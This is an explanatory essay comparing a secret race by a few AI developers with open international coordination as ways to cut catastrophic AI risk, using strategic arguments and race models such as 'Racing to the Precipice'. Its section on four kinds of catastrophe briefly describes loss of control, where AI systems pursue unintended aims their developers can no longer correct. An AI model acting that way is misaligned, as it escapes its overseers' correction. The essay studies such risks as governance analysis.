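# A small secret race or open coordination: which better reduces catastrophic risk from advanced AI?

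## What exactly is in dispute?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do essentially all human cognitive work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Several companies are trying to build both. Many people inside and outside those companies think the attempt could end in catastrophe, but they disagree about strategy. Some want a few careful developers to build these systems first and disclose little along the way. Others want companies, governments and the public to know what is happening and to agree on limits. For example, a company that has just made its models much more capable would keep quiet about it under the first plan, but under the second it would tell outsiders what the models can now do.

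A frontier developer is a company or state project able to build the most capable AI systems of its time. Frontier developers are in a race when they want to be first badly enough to trade safety for speed. The lead is the time the second-place developer will take to match the leader's current best system.

### The two strategies

The secret leader strategy is for one or a few careful developers to get ahead, disclose little, and use the lead to make AI safe. Its supporters start from the premise that somebody will build AGI whatever the cautious do, so it matters a great deal who that somebody is. News of progress is dangerous, because rivals who learn that a method works will hurry to copy it and drop precautions on the way. A careful developer with a comfortable lead can afford to stop and repair a fault. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, used to think along these lines. In the AI Futures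 Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo recalls expecting openness to set off a race "won by someone who cuts corners on safety", and thinking that the remedy was for well-meaning people to reach AGI first. (He has since changed his mind, partly because he now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless.)

The coordinated strategy is for many developers, states and the public to share information and agree on limits that bind them all. It assumes that nobody's lead is long enough to allow the slowdown that safety requires. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, and that a deal between them is therefore probably necessary. Developers that slow down together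 can keep their relative positions, which a developer slowing down alone would lose. Any such deal depends on verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others are complying. Openness also helps because outside scientists may find faults that a small team in a hurry would miss.

Some leaders of the AI industry support part of the argument for coordination. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down jointly.

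In this debate, pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities improve while development continues. A pause means temporarily stopping the development of more capable AI systems. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants pacing and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

### Four kinds of catastrophe

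People who say a strategy "reduces risk" often mean different risks. Barnett and Scher (2025) distinguish four kinds in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that thinks AI development on its present course is likely to cause human extinction.

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and can no longer correct. Misuse means that malicious or reckless people use AI to do catastrophic harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. War means a conflict between great powers over AI or because of it. The fourth, as Barnett and Scher describe it, is a harmful order that becomes permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship. Power concentration is a slightly broader term for much the same worry, that a small group, such as a government or a company's management, will gain lasting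 dominance over others through its control of advanced AI.

Barnett and Scher then rate four possible futures on each danger.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: states build the means to stop dangerous AI work, and eventually use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project: the US government races for control of AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
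| Light-Touch: private companies carry on with little regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage: states hold each other back by threatening to wreck rival projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Between the second and third rows, moving from today's light regulation to a national project reduces the risk of misuse from high to low, because one guarded project can keep dangerous models away from terrorists. The same move raises the risk of war, since other powers would see a bid for dominance, and of lock-in, since one government would hold the result. The risk of loss of control is high in both rows.

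These ratings are the judgments of two researchers, Barnett and Scher, who favour the halt. Someone who expects AI systems to be easy to control would lower the national project's rating in the first column to "low", which would make the project look much better. Barnett and Scher also list the halt as hard to implement, slow to deliver AI's benefits and incomplete as a strategy, and they give it only a middling score on lock-in. So a reader who mostly fears a terrorist with an engineered virus and one who mostly fears a tyrant can agree on every rating and still prefer different options.

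### Four separate choices

Each strategy takes a position on four questions that could be settled separately: how many developers there should be, how much they should keep secret, how fast they should go, and who decides. The secret race strategy favors a few developers who keep nearly everything secret, move fast enough to stay ahead, and make the decisions themselves. Open coordination favors many developers who keep as little secret as is safe and move slowly, and it lets everyone affected decide, mostly through their governments.

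States could merge their AI efforts into a single international laboratory that they run jointly and that admits inspectors and publishes its safety findings, somewhat as European states did for particle physics at CERN. This would be centralisation, which means merging several AI projects into one, usually under a government. Like the secret leader strategy, it would involve few developers, but the two have almost nothing else in common. The US National Project in the table is also centralisation, but one state makes the decisions and the aim is speed.

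The reverse combination is many companies working in secret, and the industry may be heading toward it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports a debate within both companies about whether to stop releasing their best models and reserve them for internal deployment, meaning a developer's own use of a model it has not released. If both did so, several companies would still be racing, but the public would see much less of the race.

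Development can also be fast and open. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights (the learned numbers that make it work). Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Fast, open development does nothing to slow the race, and it gives up the control over misuse that a guarded project would have.

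AI development could be slow without an agreement. In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, states go slowly because each expects the others to attack a project that gets too far ahead. Barnett and Scher doubt that this would be stable, because security at the main projects would have to keep terrorists out but be weak enough for rival states to see what they are doing.

Amodei's position is another mixture. He thinks a careful company does more good if it leads, because it can then move other companies toward safer habits by publishing its methods and competing for staff who care about safety. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. His approach is still a leader strategy, but with much less secrecy and, since autumn 2026, somewhat less speed.

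Secrecy comes in degrees. Kokotajlo admits he once thought "too simplistically" about it, as a spectrum from published weights to a hidden project. He now favours a compromise in which the public knows what the newest systems can do and outside scientists can study them, but the weights stay private.

But the four choices affect one another, which is probably why people bundle them. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) arranges the possibilities by how much political will each needs. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years for safety work, and the US government acting alone might secure one to three. A leading company has perhaps two to nine months of lead it could use. With the least political will, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. If these figures are right, who decides largely determines how slowly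 development can go. Similarly, parties that hide their work from each other cannot easily verify a limit on it.

### Who is ahead in late 2026

Two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, are in the lead. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, November 2026) compared the newest models on 206 difficult professional tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. The best model from any other company, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, came fifth with 10.9%. Safety filters blocked some of the two leaders' answers and lowered their scores, so their real margin over Google may be wider.

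Chinese developers trail American ones by a matter of months, though the gap depends on the test and the date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since 2023 Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested China's DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). A later Chinese model, Kimi K3, tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one popular ranking of text models, Axios reported. On hacking tasks, however, the British and American government institutes found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

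In September, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) still reported that the gap between American and Chinese AI was closing. By the end of November, reports suggested the gap might widen. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describe two obstacles for Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation, which is training one model on the answers of a more capable one, and a US rule of 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Chinese company Z.AI is behind schedule with its next flagship model. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under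 threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months.

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, which excludes the strongest ones. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Kokotajlo guesses that the public typically hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. That delay is about as long as the measured American lead over China, so the true lead could be nearly twice the published figure, or much less if Chinese developers are also holding models back. Both strategies depend on an estimate of the true lead, but nobody outside the companies is in a good position to say how large it is.

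### Why a lead of months now matters more

AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If this continues, it could become an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing AI research produce very fast progress. Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil describes the mechanism in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The stock of chips and data stays roughly fixed, but better AI systems find ways to get more research out of it, and that research yields still better systems. The loop runs through many rounds before it fizzles out, and the result might be something like ten years of progress in six months.

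Faster progress turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. If the second developer follows the same path as the first, *L* months later, and the field is advancing at a rate *r*, the gap in capability between them is about *r* × *L*. At the ordinary pace, a six-month lead equals six months of progress, roughly the gap between one model and the next release. If the field makes ten years of progress in six months, which is twenty times the ordinary pace, the same six-month lead amounts to ten years of ordinary progress, and a one-month lead amounts to twenty months.

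Both sides can use this result. A leader that far ahead might have the means to protect everyone else from careless developers, but it might equally be able to dominate everyone else. Rivals who make the same calculation have more reason to cut corners, steal the leader's model weights or attack before the gap widens. The lead is still no longer in calendar time, so a developer that stops for six months to investigate a fault uses up a six-month lead, and now loses ten years' worth of advantage by doing so. An agreement between states would also have less room for error, since a few weeks of undetected cheating could decide the outcome.

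The likelihood of such an explosion is disputed. Erdil puts it at 10–20% over the next three years, and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Some evidence favours the slower view. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The trial did not include the companies' unreleased models.

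Even people who expect very fast progress draw different conclusions from it, because they disagree about how much time safety work needs. Amodei believes an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A lead of several months provides part of that time, and an arrangement among companies in democratic countries might provide much of the rest. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, and if he is right, no developer has ever had a long enough lead.

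## Why would fewer developers mean less risk?

The case for having few developers rests on three premises:

1. Agreements get harder to reach as the number of parties grows.
2. The most reckless developer decides how much danger everyone faces, so each extra developer adds to the danger.
3. A developer with a long lead can spend it on safety.

Someone could accept that having many developers is dangerous and still doubt that a leading developer would use its lead well, so these premises need separate tests.

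### More parties, harder agreements

If every developer has to reach an agreement with every other, *n* developers need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements. Two developers need one, five need 10 and ten need 45. Each pair has its own rivalries and secrets to protect, so the work of reaching agreement grows much faster than the number of developers.

Few real agreements require a separate relationship between every pair of developers, though. If ten developers all report to one common inspector, they need ten working relationships rather than 45. Some pairs also matter more than the count suggests, since a single agreement between the United States and China would probably be harder to reach than agreements between all the pairs of American companies put together.

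A better reason to worry about the number of developers is that each one may be able to block an agreement. Suppose an agreement fails unless everybody joins, and each party independently has a 90% chance of joining. The agreement then succeeds 81% of the time with two parties, 59% with five and 35% with ten. One holdout matters this much because the developers are in what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. They may all be safer if they all slow down, but any company or country that slows down alone risks losing the race.

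A small group still has to worry about whoever it leaves out. Two leading companies might agree quickly, but their agreement will not last if a third company is four months behind and has made no commitment. So the premise that fewer developers mean less risk holds best when the leading few are well ahead of everyone else.

### The unilateralist's curse

People can be reckless even with good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes twenty well-meaning countries that could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great. One estimates that the benefits are greater, goes ahead, and changes the climate for all twenty. The country that acts is the one with the most optimistic estimate, and the most optimistic of twenty estimates is likely to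 be too optimistic. The paper uses the term "unilateralist's curse" for this tendency of somebody to act too often when many people can each take a step alone.

The model behind the argument is short. An action has a true value *V*, which nobody knows. Each of *n* agents sees *V* plus a random error and acts if the result is above zero. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. If the action is harmful, so that *V* is negative, one agent wrongly goes ahead with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). The probability that at least one of them does so is

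1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an action has a true value of −1, and agents' estimates of that value have errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent will go ahead by mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is 29% with two agents, about 50% with four, and 82% with ten. For AI, the action might be training a model that its developer wrongly believes it can control. Even if nine developers refused to train it, a tenth still could. The real odds may be worse, because this calculation leaves out the money and prestige that would tempt a developer to go ahead.

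The curse also works in reverse, when any one party can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where each of five permanent members has a veto. If an agreement has a true value of +1, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of four parties with the same random errors will misjudge it and refuse. This supports the first premise more firmly than counting pairs does.

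But the risk in this model depends on how many agents can act alone, and developers could also reduce that number by deciding together. With five agents and the same harmful action, somebody goes ahead 58% of the time if each decides separately. If only one of the five has the right to decide, the figure is 16%. If all five abide by a majority vote, it falls to 3%, because three of them would have to make the same mistake. Scientists did something similar in 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) until they could discuss the dangers. A conference at Asilomar in February 1975 settled on rules for resuming the work.

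A thoughtful agent can also escape part of the curse without talking to anyone. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that an agent's choice to act only makes a difference if nobody else acts. In that case, the others have probably considered the same question and decided against acting, which is evidence that the agent is wrong. In the essay's example, fifteen researchers could each publish a risky paper, and each one's private judgment is right 75% of the time. If they all follow their own judgment, a harmful paper comes out 99% of the time. If they reason carefully, each researcher who likes the idea publishes only about 15% of the time, and the chance of a harmful paper coming out drops to 43%. A majority vote would reduce it to about 2%.

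This reasoning requires some idea of how many others face the same choice and how good their judgment is. Developers who hide their work from one another lack this information. A secret leader also gives up the simplest remedy Bostrom and colleagues suggest, which is to share data and reasoning before deciding. The curse is therefore a good argument against having many independent developers, but it is at least as good an argument for coordination.

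### Drawing from an urn

A second argument for the same premise holds even if nobody misjudges the risk. Building an AGI system is like drawing a ball from an urn in which most balls are safe and some are disastrous. Each project draws one ball and cannot be sure beforehand which kind it will get. Even if everybody agrees that each draw has a 5% chance of disaster, it is better to draw once than ten times.

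If each project independently has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of *n* projects does so is again 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 5% this gives:

| Number of projects | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |

The argument for fewer developers assumes that one dangerous system can do more harm than the safe ones can undo. People who believe this think attack is easier than defence. An engineered virus is easier to release than to stop, and an AI system might gain a lot of power by threatening a small number of people. In that case, a careful company gains very little by building a safe system three months before a rival builds a dangerous one. Others think one success could protect everyone else, because the first developer to make a powerful system safe could share the method or use the system to check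 its rivals' work. Each view may be right at a different level of capability. The failures of 2026 have been survivable, and a good fix would have time to spread, but it might not if an AI system could design a weapon that kills billions.

The table also treats the projects' failures as independent, and they probably are not. Frontier developers train similar neural networks in similar ways, hire each other's staff and read each other's papers. If the danger lies in a flaw that all their methods share, either every project fails or none does, and the total risk stays at 5% however many projects there are. The true risk is likely to be between 5% and the table's figure. If there is an even chance that five projects fail or succeed together and an even chance that their failures are independent, the total risk is 13.8%.

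A lone project might also be less careful than each of five would be. Five projects at 5% each carry a total risk of 22.6%, so a single project is safer only if its own risk is below that. But competition might make each of the five less careful. If it doubled their individual risk to 10%, the total would be 41%, and a single project would be safer at any risk below that. How much less careful rivals make each other is the subject of the mathematical models of the race.

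Amodei objects to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. If five developers each cut their risk from 5% to 1%, the total would be 4.9%, slightly less than the risk from one developer at 5%. Cutting every project's risk to a fifth therefore helps about as much as eliminating four of the five projects.

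The number of companies is also an incomplete measure of risk, because a company takes a new risk each time it trains a much more capable system. A lone developer that trains six such systems in a row, at 5% each, runs a total risk of 26.5%, which is higher than the combined risk from five developers that build one system each and stop. Having fewer developers reduces the number of dangerous training runs only if those who remain do not carry out more of them.

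### What a lead can buy

A developer that is a week ahead of its nearest rival has to keep moving, but one that is a year ahead could stop for eleven months and still be first. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) applies this to countries and reaches a slightly odd result: if the United States speeds up now, it may race less later, because a bigger lead gives it more time to pause. (This works only if China does not speed up in response, and Forethought thinks it might.)

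The timing of the leader's pause also matters. *How to think about slowing AI*, an essay written when Google DeepMind and OpenAI led the field, argues that the most valuable time is "crunch time", the period shortly before AI systems become able to cause a catastrophe, because researchers can then study models that closely resemble the dangerous ones. On this view, a careful leader should stay ahead for now and use its lead to pause during crunch time. The essay assumes that people will be able to recognise crunch time about a year ahead, from models with nearly dangerous abilities. If they cannot, a leader following this advice could keep postponing its pause until it is too late.

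Anthropic used some of its lead for safety work in November 2026. It delayed pretraining its next frontier model (the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) by at least six weeks, to January. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), it also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) and other safety projects. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies. If Anthropic's lead was three months, it gave up about half of it.

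Lifland reports a model in which this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. Both delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only a little worse.

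These calculations measure how much later powerful AI arrives, but delay is only one purpose of a lead. A hundred engineers who switch to safety work may accomplish a good deal even if the switch barely delays powerful AI. But nobody has a comparable estimate of how much safer their work will make the next model.

### Will the leader spend it?

Critics doubt that any leader will give up enough of its lead to matter. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and described Amodei's first call for pacing as an offer to slow to 50. Häggström thinks the driver should stop the car. After reading about the 14-day wait, he raised the figure from 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

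A leading developer can have an honest reason to continue. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrated this with rough numbers. If a company thinks that AI has an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and a 60% chance in a rival's, then stopping alone doubles the risk, from 20% to 40%. But every developer that thinks itself more careful than the others can reason this way, so they will all keep going even though they cannot all be right.

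Governments reason in the same way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the US Treasury's position in September 2026 was "We can't pause", on the grounds that China would not. Forethought expects this to get worse if a country builds its lead expressly to beat a rival. The lead would be longer, but the politicians who had paid for it would find it harder to justify a pause.

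Supporters of a leader strategy can answer that Anthropic did slow down, without an agreement forcing it to or a security incident that would explain it. But six weeks at one company is weak evidence for either side, and outsiders cannot easily check how much progress a company gives up in such a delay. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway.

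### A leader with followers, and a leader without critics

A leading developer's success shows others what is possible and worth paying for. Many academics once doubted that language models would keep improving as they got bigger. One commenter on *How to think about slowing AI* suggests that if OpenAI had not invested heavily in larger models, it might have taken years or even decades for another laboratory to try. So trying to keep the field small by getting ahead can attract more developers.

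Defenders of careful companies reply that the field is already crowded, so one more careful competitor adds little pressure. They also point out that releasing a product three months early doesn't make AGI arrive three months early. This reply is stronger now than it was before ChatGPT, when there were fewer investors to attract. It is weaker for the leading company, whose results the others try to match. A leader could avoid attracting followers by hiding its progress, which is a large part of the case for secrecy.

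A leader that stays alone has no rivals to catch its mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule under which only the tallest person in a group may decide. This almost completely removes the unilateralist's curse, since there is only one decision, but it gives no protection if the tallest person has poor judgment. The same is true if the most advanced developer decides. Forethought adds that a single project would leave fewer outsiders with both the technical knowledge and the motive to expose malpractice. The project could admit outside inspectors, but it could later send them away, which it could not do with a competitor.

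Competitors can also push each other towards safety. Amodei's "Race to the Top" works partly through hiring. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and finds that after a few such conversations those companies take much more interest in it. Forethought suggests that rivals may also look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and build safer products if customers want them.

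The good effects of competition all depend on outsiders being able to tell which developers are safer, and often they can't. A company that found a good way to make AI safe might also keep it to itself as a commercial advantage. Forethought does not claim to know whether the good effects of competition outweigh the bad ones. But a developer leading in secret would lose most of the good ones, because recruits and customers can't reward a practice they have never heard of.

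### What happens if only the leaders slow down

If having few developers at the front is good, slowing them down could be harmful. Suppose two companies lead the field and three others are eight months behind. The two leaders agree to work at half speed for a year, while the others continue at full speed. The leaders make six months of progress and the followers make twelve, so the gap shrinks to two months. If the leaders stay at half speed for another four months, the gap closes and five companies are at the front. The number of pairs of leading companies rises from one to ten, and at 5% risk per company, the total risk in the urn model rises from 9.75% to 22.6%.

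*How to think about slowing AI* rates slowdowns very differently depending on who slows down and when. It rates a careful leader slowing down alone now as "bad", because that company would become irrelevant and less careful companies would build the systems that matter. An agreement among all the leading companies to slow down now is also "bad", because it "burns" the lead they will need later. The same agreement during crunch time is "great". A strong global treaty is also "great", because it leaves nobody free to catch up.

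The worked example assumes that followers keep up their speed when the leaders slow down, but followers may slow down too. *How to think about slowing AI* itself notes that progress at one company tends to help the others, through published research, released models and leaks. A commenter there argues that without leaders building ever larger computing clusters, the field would lose practical experience, suppliers would have less reason to retool, and fewer talented people would join. A leading company that shut itself down for safety reasons might also change what governments are willing to do, much as public warnings from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did.

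Slowing the leading companies could let more competitors reach the frontier, depending on how those competitors make progress. A company with its own chips and research ideas would keep closing the gap, while one that learns mostly from the leaders' papers and models would slow down with them. Some Chinese companies had trouble in late 2026 after OpenAI and Anthropic got better at preventing distillation, which suggests that at least part of their speed depended on the leaders' models.

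## What do mathematical models of the race show?

The urn model gives every project a fixed risk. But in a race, developers choose how much risk to take, and their choice depends on how many rivals they have, how much they would hate to lose, and what they know about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) combines these three factors in a small model that economists and political scientists have since extended and disputed.

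### The 2013 model

Suppose *n* teams compete to build the first AGI.

1. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds AGI first.
4. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

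A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If *μ* = 1, this lets the weakest possible team tie with the strongest possible team that takes full precautions. If *μ* = 4, a large difference in skill outweighs anything a weak team could gain by dropping precautions.

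Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

If teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, they all choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es*, so the team gains *εes*/*μ*. But its system is also *ε* more likely to cause a disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, a loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

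Suppose each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals'. A more capable team takes more care, because it will probably win anyway. It beats all *n* − 1 rivals with probability (*x*/*μ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Balancing gain and cost as before gives *es*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The line *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) solves this equation until *s* reaches its maximum of 1.

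If every team knows every other team's capability, only the top two teams matter. If the gap in capability between them is Δ and the leader's safety is *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ to overtake. Winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore tries to overtake only if *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses exactly that level. If the gap is *e* or more, the leader can choose complete safety.

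The chance of disaster is the average of 1 − *s* over all the winners (or gaps) that chance might produce:

| What teams know | Chance of disaster | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − *μ*/(*en*) | *μ* < *en* |
| Nothing | 0 | *μ* ≥ *en* |
| Their own capability (private) | 1 − *nμ*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] | *μ* < *en* − *e* + 1 |
| Their own capability (private) | (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ] | *μ* ≥ *en* − *e* + 1 |
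| Everyone's capability (public) | 1 − *μ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] | *μ* < *e* |
| Everyone's capability (public) | 1 − *μ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ] | *μ* ≥ *e* |

At *μ* = 1, where recklessness counts for as much as skill, the formulas give:

| Enmity | Teams | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
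| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72.2% | 67.2% |

These figures are not forecasts, since nobody knows *μ* or *e* for the real race, but comparing them is more useful. Five teams are more dangerous than two in every column. In the public case, this is because the leader's average gap over the next team shrinks as the number of teams grows. The average gap is *μ*/(*n* + 1), which is a third of *μ* with two teams and a sixth with five.

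Enmity between teams matters about as much as the number of teams. When capabilities are public, halving the enmity among five teams lowers the risk from 83.3% to 67.2%, while removing three of the teams lowers it to 66.7%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing both, by merging teams and building trust between those that remain.

### When knowledge helps and when it hurts

The paper's most surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. This has little practical use now that developers test their own models constantly. The choice today is between private and public knowledge, and secrecy is not consistently safer in the model. With enmity at 0.5, the table shows that public knowledge is safer. A team that can see it is half a point ahead in capability takes full precautions. A team that knows only its own capability can't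 be as sure of its lead, so with two teams, even one with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of only two thirds.

Private knowledge becomes safer than public knowledge when skill matters more. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, this happens once *μ* passes about 1.7. At *μ* = 4, the risk is 4.7% with private knowledge and 12.0% with public. Only weak teams take risks when knowledge is private, so a reckless team can win only if every team is weak. That happens far less often than the top two teams being close in skill, which is all a reckless win requires when knowledge is public.

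This also produces an exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. With private knowledge, *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Extra rivals make a weak team more reckless, but they also make it less likely that a weak team wins. The exception appears only when *μ* is above about 3.8, and if the same teams could see each other, going from two to five would raise the risk from 12.0% to 26.5%. Armstrong and colleagues note that anyone who split up teams to exploit this exception would have to make sure the teams did not remember each other's capabilities.

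The secret leader strategy, in which the leader watches its rivals while they know little about it, does not quite match any of the three cases. Armstrong and colleagues do not analyse it, but their method extends to it. With two teams at *μ* = 1, the weaker one, with capability *y*, assumes that all knowledge is private and sets its level of care at *y*/(*e* + 1). The stronger one can see this, so it takes as much care as it can while still winning, which is Δ + *y*/(*e* + 1). The risk is then 50% at full enmity, well below the 66.7% in both of the other informed cases. At enmity of 0.5 it is 44.4%, slightly higher than under public knowledge.

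So one-way secrecy can help, at least between bitter rivals, but only if the rival doesn't suspect that the leader is hiding something. If it does, it may cut back further on safety. The result also depends on the stronger team knowing more about its rival than the rival knows about it, because a weaker team with good spies could use what it learns to overtake the leader.

### How decisive is a small lead?

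In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), published in draft by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), adds luck. In its model, a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, the leading state wins 52% of the time if *m* = 1, 65% if *m* = 6, and 99% if *m* = 50. The 2013 model is the case where *m* is infinite.

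More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting corners is more likely to help a state win. Decisiveness also determines whether openness is safer than secrecy. In the paper's main example, with two fairly hostile states, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness, *m*, is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above. When states learn where they stand, those far apart become more cautious and those close together race harder. If luck plays a large part, even close rivals gain little from recklessness, so the added caution outweighs the harder racing.

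Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with weapons and space programmes. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but offered no proof. The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented that rush. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it led the United States to speed up a satellite programme it had not been hurrying. These are hand-picked examples that fit the model, so they show how it might work more than they test it.

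*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a GovAI draft, suggests that how decisive the AI race is depends on how progress happens. If developers mainly add computing power to methods everybody knows, the one with the most computing power will probably win. If they are still searching for the right algorithm, anyone might find it. An intelligence explosion would make the race more decisive because each month of lead would be worth more. That would strengthen the argument for secrecy, but it would also make any race more dangerous.

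Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's system is also dangerous, both states take less care, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit. A careful leader then cannot make the world safe just by winning.

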